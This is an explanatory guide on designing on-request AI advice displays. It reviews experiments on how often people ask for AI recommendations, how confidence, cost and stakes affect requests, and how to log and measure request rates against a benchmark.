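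For recommendations, a sensible rule is to show unrequested advice only when the AI is highly confident and the user's answer contradicts the advice. Designers should set the confidence threshold using test data from cases where the AI and users disagree. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only about 64% of those where it disagreed with participants. A designer who set the threshold from overall accuracy would interrupt people with wrong advice far more often than expected.

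Kokje and colleagues tested the on-request and disagreement-only displays in separate experiments with different participants, so their results don't show which is better. A team choosing between the two would have to test both on its own task.

### What to log

Logging is easy to set up correctly at the start but hard to repair later. The most common gap is probably storing the AI's recommendation only when the user asks for it. Without the recommendations users didn't see, nobody can tell how often people went wrong on cases where the AI could have helped them.

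| Record for every case | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation and confidence, seen or not | Separate rates for right-AI and wrong-AI cases |
| The correct answer, once someone establishes it | Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance |
| Whether and when the user asked | The request rate, and whether people looked at the case first |
| Exactly what appeared in reply, with the model version | Tracing a change in behaviour to a change in the system |
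| The final answer, or a decision to refer the case | Follow rates, and a count of undecided cases |
| A first answer, on a random sample of cases | Unaided accuracy, and errors that the advice caused |

If users request advice through a chat box, the log should hold the full text of each question and reply. Someone has to label whether each reply contained a recommendation, since only those exchanges count as advice seen. It also helps to label whether the question already stated an answer. If people follow the AI much more often after these leading questions than after neutral ones, some of the apparent reliance is the chatbot repeating what they had already decided.

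## How often people ask

In experiments that hid a recommendation until people asked for it, people requested it in about a fifth to just over half of cases. In the first face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants asked for the recommendation on 26.5% of pairs. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, let people buy a prediction of whether a written statement was a lie, and about a third did. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had students type a code to reveal a forecast, and the students revealed it in between a fifth and a half of rounds, depending on the length of the code and the time allowed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people an optional chatbot while they solved reasoning puzzles, and people used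 it on just over half of the puzzles.

| Study | Task | Cost of asking | What users knew about the AI's quality | Request rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sinchaisri | Forecasts for a city | Typing a ten-character code in 8 seconds | What they had learned from results in earlier rounds | 19.6% |
| Kokje and colleagues | Matching faces | One keypress | That it could err, but not how often | 26.5% |
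| von Schenk and colleagues | Spotting lies in short texts | £0.05, with £0.50 for a right answer | That it beat people on average | 31.4% |
| Liu and Sinchaisri | Forecasts for a city | Typing a four-character code in 10 seconds | What they had learned from results in earlier rounds | 50.7% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Reasoning puzzles | Typing a question to a chatbot | Nothing about its accuracy | About 54% |

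These rates measure different things. In the lie-detection study, each person judged a single statement, so 31.4% is a share of people. The students in the forecasting study could already see a recommendation from another AI, so they were deciding whether to get a second opinion.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The survey had ChatGPT built in, running GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly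 made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

In Study 1, 238 people in a laboratory could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access used it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would give the right answer and 52.8% of those where it would give the wrong one. The rates were almost equal because people couldn't tell beforehand whether the answer would be right. After asking, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's abstract). Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

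The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives a better estimate. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people used it, the 14-point loss is about 27 extra errors per 100 requests that returned a wrong answer, and the 25-point gain is about 46 extra correct answers per 100 requests that returned a right one. Study 2 supports this assumption, since participants who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people do without it.

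The accuracy formula also gives an estimate of how people did on the puzzles where they didn't ask for advice. On puzzles where the AI was right, requests account for 50 of the 71 points of accuracy (the 54.4% of puzzles where people asked, multiplied by the 92.7% of the time they followed the advice). The other 21 points come from the 45.6% of puzzles where they didn't ask, so they solved about 45% of those, the same as people with no chatbot. These puzzles were apparently no easier for them than the rest, so a request rate above 50% doesn't show that people chose well when to ask.

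Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence did not fall detectably among people who happened to get more wrong answers, but they received no feedback telling them so. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

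### Difficulty

We would expect people to request advice more often when a task is hard, and some of the figures fit. Participants in the face-matching research judged about 88% of pairs correctly alone and requested advice on about a quarter of pairs. People solved fewer than half of the puzzles unaided and requested advice on about half.

The lie-detection study doesn't fit this pattern. Each statement described what its writer planned to do at the weekend, and half of the statements were false. Judges with no algorithm were right 46.5% of the time, no better than chance. The algorithm, which von Schenk and colleagues had trained on 1,536 such statements, was right 66.9% of the time. Only a third of the judges who could buy its prediction did. One likely reason is that people don't always notice when a task is hard. A reader gets no sign that they are misjudging a plausible paragraph about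 a trip to the beach, so they have no particular reason to ask.

Time pressure makes a task harder in a way people notice, but it also leaves less time to ask for help. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people access to a chatbot and gave about half of them a 30-second countdown for each puzzle. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. The countdown cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, yet on the other puzzles, people with the countdown used the chatbot 49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for people without the countdown. Typing a question and reading the reply used up some of the 30 seconds, and this probably offset the greater need for help. A button that brought up a one-word answer might have given a different result.

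Once they had asked for advice, people under time pressure were no more selective about which answers they followed. They followed right answers less often than people with unlimited time (67.4% against 80.3%) and wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), though the difference between these two drops could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong when time ran out, so some of the people who didn't follow a right answer may have run out of time to enter it.

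### Effort and price

Liu and Sinchaisri provide the most detailed evidence on how effort affects requests for advice. Sixty-nine university students played a city manager and forecast such things as the number of applications to a grant scheme. In each round they made a first forecast, saw advice from the city's own AI system, and could then get a forecast from a "personal AI" by typing a code correctly before time ran out. With ten seconds allowed, they got this forecast in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, 43.5% with six, 39.9% with eight and 29.7% with ten. With only eight seconds to type ten characters, the rate fell to 19.6%.

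Much of that fall came from failed attempts. The students attempted 53.6% of the four-character codes and about 42% of the ten-character ones, so the extra typing prevented only about one attempt in five. When students had eight seconds to type ten characters, 31 of the 58 attempts failed. A designer who counted only the replies people saw would wrongly conclude that interest had collapsed, because most of the people who wanted help at the start still wanted it.

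The order of the rounds makes the effect of effort less certain. Every student got the codes from shortest to longest, with different forecasting tasks each time, so boredom, practice or the tasks themselves could explain part of the decline, as Liu and Sinchaisri acknowledge. The effort was also unusual, since few workplace tools make people work against a time limit to see a recommendation.

In the lie-detection study, a prediction cost £0.05 and a correct judgement earned £0.50. Two-thirds of the judges declined to buy the prediction. Under the rule that asking is worthwhile when *p* < *a* − *k*/*V*, judges should have bought it if their confidence in their own judgement was more than ten percentage points below the algorithm's accuracy, which means below about 57%. A judge who was guessing would have gained about £0.035 on average after the fee.

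People who declined the prediction were not necessarily careless. They knew that the algorithm did better than people on average but not that it was right 67% of the time, and anyone who thought it was right only 58% of the time would have been correct to refuse. Calling a statement a lie could also cost its author a bonus, so some judges may have preferred not to know. The study tested only one price. Von Schenk and colleagues suspect that more people would ask for a free prediction but that they would follow it less, because they would not have committed to using it.

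### Stakes

Higher stakes can raise or lower the request rate. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered experiment that shows why. Participants count objects in pictures under time pressure and can reveal a recommendation that is right two-thirds of the time. They earn $0.25 for each correct answer and lose $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group.

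The penalty raises the value of being right, because correcting a wrong answer both earns the reward and avoids the penalty. *V* in the rule for asking is therefore the reward plus the penalty, which is $0.375, $0.50 or $0.625. Someone who would be right half the time alone gains, on average, a sixth of that amount per task by following the AI, so the recommendation is worth about 6 cents with the lowest penalty and 10 cents with the highest. If asking takes the same effort in every group, people should ask more as the penalty rises. Chupak and colleagues also measure how much people will pay for access to the AI, and they expect a similar effect there. They had scheduled the experiment to run until early October 2026, and it has no published results yet.

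But people also try harder when more is at stake, and someone who has worked out the answer doesn't need to ask. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave paid 238 of the 450 participants $0.20 for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them at once whether each answer was right. Without the chatbot, those participants answered the puzzle correctly 64.2% of the time, against 42.4% for the rest. People who are right 64% of the time on their own have little to gain from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time.

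The payments and feedback also changed how people used the replies. They rejected wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right ones 92.2% of the time, up from 87.6%. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, far fewer than they solved without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Shaw and Nave report how often each group in Study 3 followed the chatbot but not how often each group asked it, so it is still unclear whether people with more at stake ask more often.

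### What people believe about the AI

The rule for asking compares the AI's accuracy with the user's own, and people's beliefs about that comparison predict who asks. At the end of the lie-detection study, judges rated how well they expected the algorithm to do. Judges who rated its performance relative to the average person one standard deviation higher were 6.5 percentage points more likely to have requested a prediction, and the figure for its performance relative to themselves was 4.7 points. Judges who expected more false accusations from it asked less. Their estimates of its overall accuracy did not detectably predict requests, which makes sense if people care about whether it is better than they are. All of these are correlations, and the judges answered the questions after the task, when some had already seen a prediction.

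Telling people how accurate an AI is should change these beliefs, but only if the figure surprises them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) had people read transcripts of a television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. For some, the AI was right on 20% of transcripts, which is worse than picking at random. For others, it was right on 60%. People who didn't know that their AI was poor relied on it and ended up less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew avoided the loss. People relied on the better AI about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy, because it was about as good as they had assumed.

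Nobody in that experiment had to ask for the AI's guess, so it is indirect evidence about how often people ask. If expectations affect requests in the same way, publishing an accuracy figure would reduce requests to an inaccurate AI and do little to increase requests to an accurate one. Before advertising the AI's accuracy to raise a low request rate, a designer should find out how accurate users already think it is.

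Expectations also depend on the kind of task. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, concludes that people ask an AI for advice more when they see it as competent, just as they do with human advisers. In one experiment it describes, people preferred to ask a human what emotion a face was showing and an AI for help with a sum. The request rate in a pilot on numerical cases may therefore be a poor predictor of how often people will ask the same tool for advice on cases they regard as matters of human judgement.

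People with more general trust in AI also used it more often in Study 1 of Shaw and Nave. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 1.64 times the odds of using the chatbot on a given puzzle. People with more trust were also more likely to follow wrong answers, so the heaviest users were among the least careful. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot for seven puzzles may well have raised the trust they reported.

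### People who never ask

Some people ask for AI advice much more often than others, which averages don't show. Of the 69 students in the forecasting study, 20 never got the personal AI's forecast in ten rounds, and three got it every time. In Study 2 of Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. Papenkordt similarly found that about half of the participants never requested explanations.

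Personality explains some of this difference. People with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, used the chatbot less in Study 1. Study 2 found a weaker tendency in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had no reliable link with use in either study. Baines and colleagues report that overconfident people ask for less advice from both AI and humans. Anxious people ask human advisers for more advice, but people who are anxious about technology find AI advisers less useful and less acceptable.

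Whether designers should worry about people who never ask for advice depends on what those people would do with it if it appeared anyway. The lie-detection study allows a rough test of this. Von Schenk and colleagues randomly divided 2,040 judges into four equal groups. One group had no algorithm, one saw its prediction automatically, and one could buy the prediction. The fourth could also try to buy it, but every buyer got a refund and a message that the prediction was unavailable.

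Withholding predictions at random from the refund group provides a test that would have been useful in the explanation studies. Judges who asked for a prediction and didn't get one called the statement a lie 28.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for judges who didn't ask, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges who asked and got a prediction called the statement a lie 58.1% of the time. Since the people who asked were much the same in both groups, the prediction itself must have changed their answers.

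Buyers followed the prediction 88.1% of the time, while judges who saw it automatically followed it 57.1% of the time. The gap was widest when the prediction was "lie", which 84.9% of buyers followed, compared with 40.2% of judges who saw it automatically. Asking may have no effect of its own, and the request rate may simply show how many people are open to the advice. Suppose that 31% of the judges who saw the prediction automatically would have bought it and followed it as often as buyers did, while the other 69% ignored it and made accusations at the non-buyers' rate of 19.7%. Together, they would have followed a "lie" prediction about 40% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Von Schenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a similar calculation on accusations overall.

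Judges who saw the prediction automatically were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for those who could buy it. If everyone who didn't want the advice ignored it, the two groups should be equally accurate. With 510 people in each group, the gap is borderline statistically significant, so the study doesn't rule out that showing the prediction to everyone helped some people who would never have asked for it.

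### Optional advice at work

None of the experiments in the table observed professionals doing their own jobs. The longest record of optional advice in the workplace comes from medicine, where researchers compared on-request and automatic decision support well before current AI. Those systems mostly applied clinical guidelines to a patient's electronic record.

van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008), in *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*, ran the most direct test. Dyslipidaemia is an unhealthy level of fats in the blood, such as high cholesterol. The trial randomly assigned whole general practices in the Netherlands to get automatic alerts, support that the doctor had to open, or neither. It was large, with 38 practices, 77 doctors and 87,886 patients, according to De Jonghe, in *Aide électronique à la décision médicale*, a Belgian appraisal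 of the trial. The alerts significantly improved both screening and treatment. Doctors with on-request support treated 40% of the patients who needed treatment, against 36% for doctors with no support. The estimated ratio between the groups was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.50, so the trial could not distinguish on-request support from none.

Treatment rates can't show whether the doctors seldom opened the tool or opened it and ignored its recommendations, but there is good reason to expect that they seldom opened it. In a face-matching experiment, participants are given a question in every case and only have to decide whether they want help with it. Without an alert, a doctor seeing a patient about a sore knee has to realise that cholesterol is worth considering before they can ask for advice about it. Request rates from experiments are therefore probably too high for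 any tool whose main value is in pointing out decisions that the user has overlooked.

Automatic alerts don't always work either. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support* (2008), which involved 28 primary care physicians, notes as background that doctors ignore the vast majority of prescribing alerts because they are clinically irrelevant. Later trials of cholesterol alerts have had mixed results, according to *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management*. Prompts to doctors increased statin prescribing in a trial of 28 American primary care practices. In a trial of 82 American cardiologists, neither active nor passive decision support had changed statin prescribing after six months. Another trial, with 96 clinicians, found a small increase that could have been due to chance.

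Surveys of how much people use AI are a poor substitute for a request rate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants reported how often they used chatbots. About 43% used them several times a day, but only 45% asked for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never asked for it. For work or study tasks, 22% used AI several times a day and 17% never did. Heavy use of a chatbot therefore doesn't imply asking it what to decide. The answers also don't include how many decisions people made, so someone who asks three times a day may be asking about every decision or one in fifty. Only a log of the cases in which they could have asked would distinguish these possibilities.

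### Measuring the rate

The simplest request rate is the pooled rate, which divides all requests by all cases where users could have asked. A pooled rate of 50% could mean that everyone asks about half of their cases, or that half of the users always ask and the rest never do. If users are split this way, the designer has two problems to solve, because half the users effectively have an always-on display and the other half have no AI.

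In Liu and Sinchaisri's study, 69 students each had two rounds with a four-character code, and they got the forecast in 50.7% of those rounds. If every student had the same 50.7% chance of getting it in each round, independently, about 17 would have got it in neither round, 34 in one and 18 in both. The actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29, so most students were consistent across the two rounds and relatively few asked in only one.

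This consistency also limits how much researchers can learn from each person. If ρ is the correlation between one person's requests on different cases, then *n* cases from the same person carry as much information about the average rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) cases from different people. The students' numbers give a ρ of about 0.65. At that value, 6,400 cases from 80 people who judge 80 each carry only as much information as about 120 independent cases, so recruiting more people helps far more than adding cases per person. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole participants, as Liu and Sinchaisri did, because treating each case as independent would make it much too narrow.

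A useful report gives the pooled request rate, the share of people who never asked, the share who asked nearly every time, and the median person's rate. It also defines what counted as a request. If people must enter a code or pay a fee to see the advice, attempts and successful requests can differ widely. If the advice comes through a chat box, people can open the chat without getting a recommendation. Chupak and colleagues log when a participant reveals the AI's answer separately from when the participant copies it with a button, so the request rate and the follow rate can be measured separately.

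The rate can also drift during a session as people lose their curiosity, get tired or learn what the AI is good at. If it falls steadily from 60% at the start to 20% at the end, the pooled rate would be 40%, but 20% would better forecast the following week. To see the drift, a team can plot the rate in blocks of about ten cases, with the cases in a different random order for each person. Otherwise, a run of hard cases near the end would look like growing interest in the AI. A separate plot of the people who asked at least once in the first block would help show whether a falling average means that everyone is asking a little less or that some people have stopped.

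## Checking whether people ask when they are unsure

A request rate of 30% could come from people who ask about the 30% of cases where they most need help, or from people who press the button at random. To tell the two apart, a designer needs a benchmark for which cases are worth asking about. For tasks with two possible answers, the rule for weighing the cost of a request gives one. With the cost expressed as *c* percentage points of accuracy, someone who is right with probability *p* should consult an AI that is right with probability *a* when

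p < a − c.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and a user dislikes the effort of asking as much as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. They should ask whenever they are less than 80% sure of their own answer. If they are 60% sure, asking and following the reply adds 25 points to their chance of being right, five times what is needed to justify the effort.

The rule works only if *p* is accurate, but users have to estimate it from how confident they feel. People are calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so a calibrated person is right on 90% of the cases where they feel 90% sure. Someone who feels 90% sure on cases where they are right only 70% of the time won't ask, because 90% is above the 80% threshold. Asking the AI and following its advice would have raised their accuracy to 85%, so they lose 15 points of accuracy, or 10 after allowing for the effort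 they saved.

Asking for the advice would not have been enough to recover that loss. A person who feels 90% sure, and believes the AI is right 85% of the time, has good reason, given those beliefs, to keep their answer when the AI disagrees. Overconfidence therefore stops people both from asking for advice and from taking it, and always showing the advice solves only the first problem.

A person's confidence can be wrong in its overall level or in how it ranks cases. Someone who is 15 points too confident about everything still knows which of their cases are weakest, so they ask about the right cases first but stop too soon. Someone whose confidence is right on average but who can't tell their weak cases from their strong ones asks about the right number of cases, but often the wrong ones. Many researchers measure only the ranking, but the benchmark also requires the level because it compares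 the person's confidence with the AI's accuracy.

The value of *a* should be the AI's accuracy on cases that leave the user this unsure, which may be well below its overall accuracy. For example, a blurred photograph is hard for a border officer and probably for a face-recognition model too. If the AI is right on only 73% of the cases where a user feels 70% sure, asking adds 3 points, less than the 5 needed to make it worthwhile.

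### When the AI reports its own confidence

Many systems can attach a confidence figure to each recommendation, and this changes when it pays to ask. Suppose the AI that is right 85% of the time is 97% sure on half of its cases and 73% sure on the other half, and that both figures are accurate. If the figure arrives with the recommendation, a user who is 80% sure can switch to the AI's answer when it is 97% sure and keep their own when it is 73% sure. They gain 17 points on half of the cases and nothing on the rest, which averages 8.5 points. Without the figure they would gain only 5, just enough to cover the cost. In general, with *aᵢ* for the AI's confidence on a case, it pays to ask when

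the average of max(aᵢ − p, 0) > c.

In this example the threshold rises from 80% to 87%, so people should ask more often because they can discard the weak replies.

If the display shows the AI's confidence before the request and hides only its answer, each case has its own threshold of *aᵢ* − *c*. The user should ask when less than 92% sure on cases where the AI is 97% sure, and when less than 68% sure on cases where it is 73% sure. Applying the single 80% threshold to this display would mark some sensible choices as errors. For example, a person who is 75% sure would be marked wrong for not consulting an AI that is 73% sure.

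People seem able to use information about an AI's confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Kumar describe a study in which participants' reliance depended on their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy. But the AI's stated confidence has to match its accuracy. If an AI claims 97% confidence and is right 85% of the time, users request advice on the wrong cases and are more willing to follow it.

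### Evidence that confidence drives requests

The clearest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*. Twenty-four people each judged 480 times which of two boxes held more dots. They answered on a scale from "certainly left" to "certainly right", so one click recorded both their answer and how sure they were. In half of the blocks, they could then give up one point to hear an adviser's opinion and revise their answer. The adviser was a recorded voice with a picture of a smiling woman, so it simulated a person, not an AI. A right final answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five. Skipping the advice saved no time.

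Participants bought advice on 25% of these trials. Across everyone's trials, the chance of buying it fell from about 80% at the lowest confidence to zero at the highest. Trial difficulty made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence.

The scoring allows a rough comparison with the benchmark. Asking took away one point, a tenth of the ten-point gap between a right answer and a wrong one, so *c* was 10 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers set the adviser to be about 10 percentage points more accurate than the participant. Asking therefore broke even on average and raised the expected score whenever a participant was less sure than usual. A calibrated person would probably have asked on closer to half of the trials, so 25% looks low. The comparison can't be exact because participants marked a position on a scale rather than giving a probability.

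Individuals differed widely around these averages, with request rates from 1% to 79%. Pescetelli and colleagues measured how consistently each person's requests followed their confidence, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means the person always asked below some level of confidence and never above it. The average was 0.77, but individuals ranged from 0.41 to 0.97, so some participants asked almost exactly when they felt unsure, while for others confidence made no difference. People whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy also followed it more consistently when deciding whether to ask (a correlation of 0.67).

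Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested a setting closer to a real on-request display. Students judged whether a field of moving dots drifted left or right, and could press a key to get an algorithm's recommendation after a one-second wait. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard trials. Without its help, they were right on about 95% of the easy trials and 53% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to ask on every hard trial and never on an easy one.

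In the experiment with 162 students, those who had practised on both easy and hard trials asked for advice on 8% of the easy trials and 40% of the hard ones. Those who had practised only on easy trials also asked on 8% of the easy ones, but on only 30% of the hard ones. People seem to have learned from doing badly that they needed help. In a follow-up with 65 students, the researchers paid a bonus for good results on hard trials and told half of the students that the best strategy was to ask on those trials. Those students asked on 56% of the hard trials and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

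Students thus chose well when to ask, but they asked too rarely. In the larger experiment they scored 61% on the hard trials, and would have scored about 70% if they had always asked for the advice and followed it. Liang and colleagues suspect that some students wanted to practise and saw the algorithm as a last resort. People asked more often on harder trials, probably because they were less confident, but the experiments did not relate requests to confidence on each trial. Difficulty may have affected requests here, and not in the experiment with the boxes, because the gap between easy and hard trials was much larger. Accuracy on the easy and hard boxes differed by only ten points, and participants felt almost equally sure about both.

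In all four studies in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), more confident people gave advice less weight. In three of the studies everyone saw the advice, and the outcome was how far people moved their estimates towards it. The other study was a survey in which co-workers rated how open 208 professionals were to other people's input. Researchers also often cite the paper as evidence that confident people ask for less advice, but its results are about following advice, so they belong to the follow rate in the accuracy formula rather than the request rate.

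Generative AI may weaken the link between doubt and asking for advice, because people also use it to save work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They first rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's, and then could press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. They asked to see the plan for 81% of events, and 126 of the 200 asked every time. The odds of asking were about a fifth as high when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, and about five times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher.

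Both results fit the benchmark, which compares *p* with *a*. The very high request rate also fits if *c* can be negative, because editing a finished plan is less work than writing one, and people may ask even when they think they could do as well alone. The data are from early 2024, and people may well ask more readily now that the models are better. The analysis also doesn't separate low ratings from generally unconfident people and low ratings from confident people facing an unfamiliar event, though only the second kind shows someone choosing the right cases to ask about.

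### Feeling unsure, being wrong and getting wrong advice

Even if people ask for advice more often when they feel unsure, showing it only on request can work badly. It also matters whether people feel unsure about the cases they would get wrong, and whether they ask less often when the AI is wrong.

| Question | What to compare | What goes wrong if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do people ask more when they feel unsure? | Request rates at low and high confidence | People miss help on cases where they know they need it |
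| Do they feel unsure when they would be wrong? | Confidence on cases they get right and wrong unaided | Overconfident people miss right advice, and underconfident people expose right answers to wrong advice |
| Do they avoid asking when the AI is wrong? | Request rates on right-AI and wrong-AI cases | People see wrong advice when they are least able to reject it |

The evidence on whether people feel unsure when they are wrong is mixed. In the experiment with the boxes, average confidence was 18 out of 50 when the first answer was right and 14 when it was wrong. This small gap was enough for people to buy advice more often when they were wrong. Confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy on hard trials than on easy ones, but requests followed confidence slightly more consistently on the hard trials, so people can keep acting on their doubt even as it becomes less informative.

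See and colleagues show that confidence can rise with no change in accuracy. They asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars, then randomly assigned some to write about a time when they had power over others and some about a time when they lacked it. The first group felt more confident in the estimates they had already made (4.32 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale), although those estimates were no more accurate. When shown an adviser's figures, which were correct to the nearest dollar, the first group moved their estimates 19% of the way towards them, compared with 28% for the second group. If the same happens at work, senior staff may be among the least likely to ask for AI advice, whatever their skill on the case in hand.

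As one measure of quality in the planning experiment, Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each of the AI's plans to see who would put it back. People who thought they were good at planning were not detectably more likely to include the step than people who didn't. Few plans included it, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

Overconfident people ask for advice less often, so they see less wrong advice and overreliance falls. But they also see less right advice, which is far more common when the AI is good. Underconfident people ask more often, so they see more of both and overreliance rises. For example, if someone who is right 90% of the time feels only 60% sure, and so always asks and follows an AI that is 85% accurate, their accuracy falls by 5 points. Most of the AI's errors replace answers they would have got right.

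Hiding advice from overconfident people probably lowers their accuracy less than the benchmark suggests, because many of them would have ignored it anyway. In the blocks where advice was free, participants in the experiment with the boxes changed their minds only 32% of the time when the adviser disagreed. That rate fell from 54% in the quarter of trials where they were initially least confident to 11% in the quarter where they were most confident. The person who feels 90% sure and is right 70% of the time loses 15 points of accuracy by not asking. If they switched on 11% of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right, showing them the advice would recover less than 2 of those points. An always-on display might recover more, because the person sees the advice before settling on an answer.

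Being well calibrated about their own answers doesn't help people avoid asking for advice when the AI is wrong, because they have little basis for judging a recommendation they haven't seen. Shaw and Nave's participants used the chatbot on almost the same share of puzzles whether it was set to give right or wrong answers.

A high request rate on cases where the AI is wrong is not enough to show that people ask badly, because people and the AI may find the same cases hard. Suppose 40 of 100 cases are hard. People are right on 60% of the hard cases and 95% of the easy ones, and they know which are which, so they ask about all the hard cases and none of the easy ones. The AI is right on 70% of the hard cases and 95% of the easy ones, so it is wrong on 12 hard cases and 3 easy ones, and right on the other 85. People therefore ask on 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong and only 33% of the cases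 where it is right. Their requests are still sensible, because the AI's accuracy on hard cases is 10 points higher than theirs.

People who are unsure tend to accept the advice they request. On hard trials in the dot-motion experiments, students agreed with requested recommendations at least 83% of the time on average in every condition, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. On easy trials, where they could see the answer for themselves, they agreed with nearly all the right recommendations and overruled many of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong recommendations is overreliance by the usual definition, but on the hard trials the best available strategy was to follow the algorithm every time, because students who were barely better than chance had no way to pick out the 30% of recommendations that were wrong.

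The results are more worrying in the planning experiment, where people could check parts of a longer piece of advice. Among plans written after a request, 15% included the step that the researchers had removed, compared with 30% of plans written without a request. People chose whether to ask, so part of this gap may reflect who asked. The plans written with advice were also more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. GPT-4 scored both measures, and it may favour plans that resemble its own.

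### Comparing requests with the benchmark

A team can check all three questions in one test, provided that it collects the data in the right order:

1. Show the case with no advice and no way to request it.
2. Record a first answer and the user's estimate, from 50% to 100%, of the chance that it is right.
3. Unlock the button, record whether the user asks, and record the final answer.
4. Group the cases into bands of confidence. For each band, calculate the request rate, the share of first answers that were right and the share of the AI's recommendations that were right.
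5. Compare the request rate in each band with the benchmark.

People have to rate their confidence before they see any advice, because advice changes it. In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned some to see AI advice, and seeing it raised their confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. A rating at the end of the case would make people who asked look surer than they were when they decided to ask. The rating should be a probability, because ratings on a seven-point scale can be used to rank cases but can't be compared with *a* − *c*.

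This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases, 200 in each band. The AI is right in 85% of the cases, and each request carries a 5-point penalty. The last column is the AI's accuracy minus the person's, minus the penalty.

| Stated confidence | Right unaided | AI right | Request rate | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 55% | 79% | 70% | 19 points |
| 60–69% | 62% | 83% | 55% | 16 points |
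| 70–79% | 68% | 86% | 35% | 13 points |
| 80–89% | 74% | 88% | 15% | 9 points |
| 90–100% | 88% | 89% | 5% | −4 points |

These users do ask more when they feel unsure, as the request rate falls steadily with rising confidence. But in the three lowest bands, they often didn't ask even when their own estimates implied that asking was worthwhile. Multiplying each band's missed requests by the gain from asking and averaging over all 1,000 cases gives a loss of about 4.3 points. In the 80–89% band, people felt too sure to ask but were right only 74% of the time, adding another 1.5 points to the loss. Unnecessary requests in the top band add almost nothing to it. These figures assume that users follow the advice they ask for, and that within a band they ask about cases no harder than the rest.

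The two losses need different remedies. People who feel unsure and still don't ask may find the button a nuisance or underestimate the AI's accuracy, so the team should ask them how accurate they think it is. If they say 70%, better information may help. If they say 85%, the problem is more likely to be effort or pride. An easier button won't help people who feel sure but are wrong. They need feedback on their own accuracy, or advice that appears without a request when the AI is confident that they are wrong.

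A second plot shows each case's request rate against unaided accuracy instead of confidence. To measure unaided accuracy, a separate group judges every case without AI, and the share who get a case right shows how hard it is. If requests fall with confidence but hardly vary with unaided accuracy, people are asking when they feel unsure, but how unsure they feel doesn't match how hard the case is. The most useful cases to look at are those that most people get wrong and few ask about. In face matching, these might be pairs of strangers who look alike.

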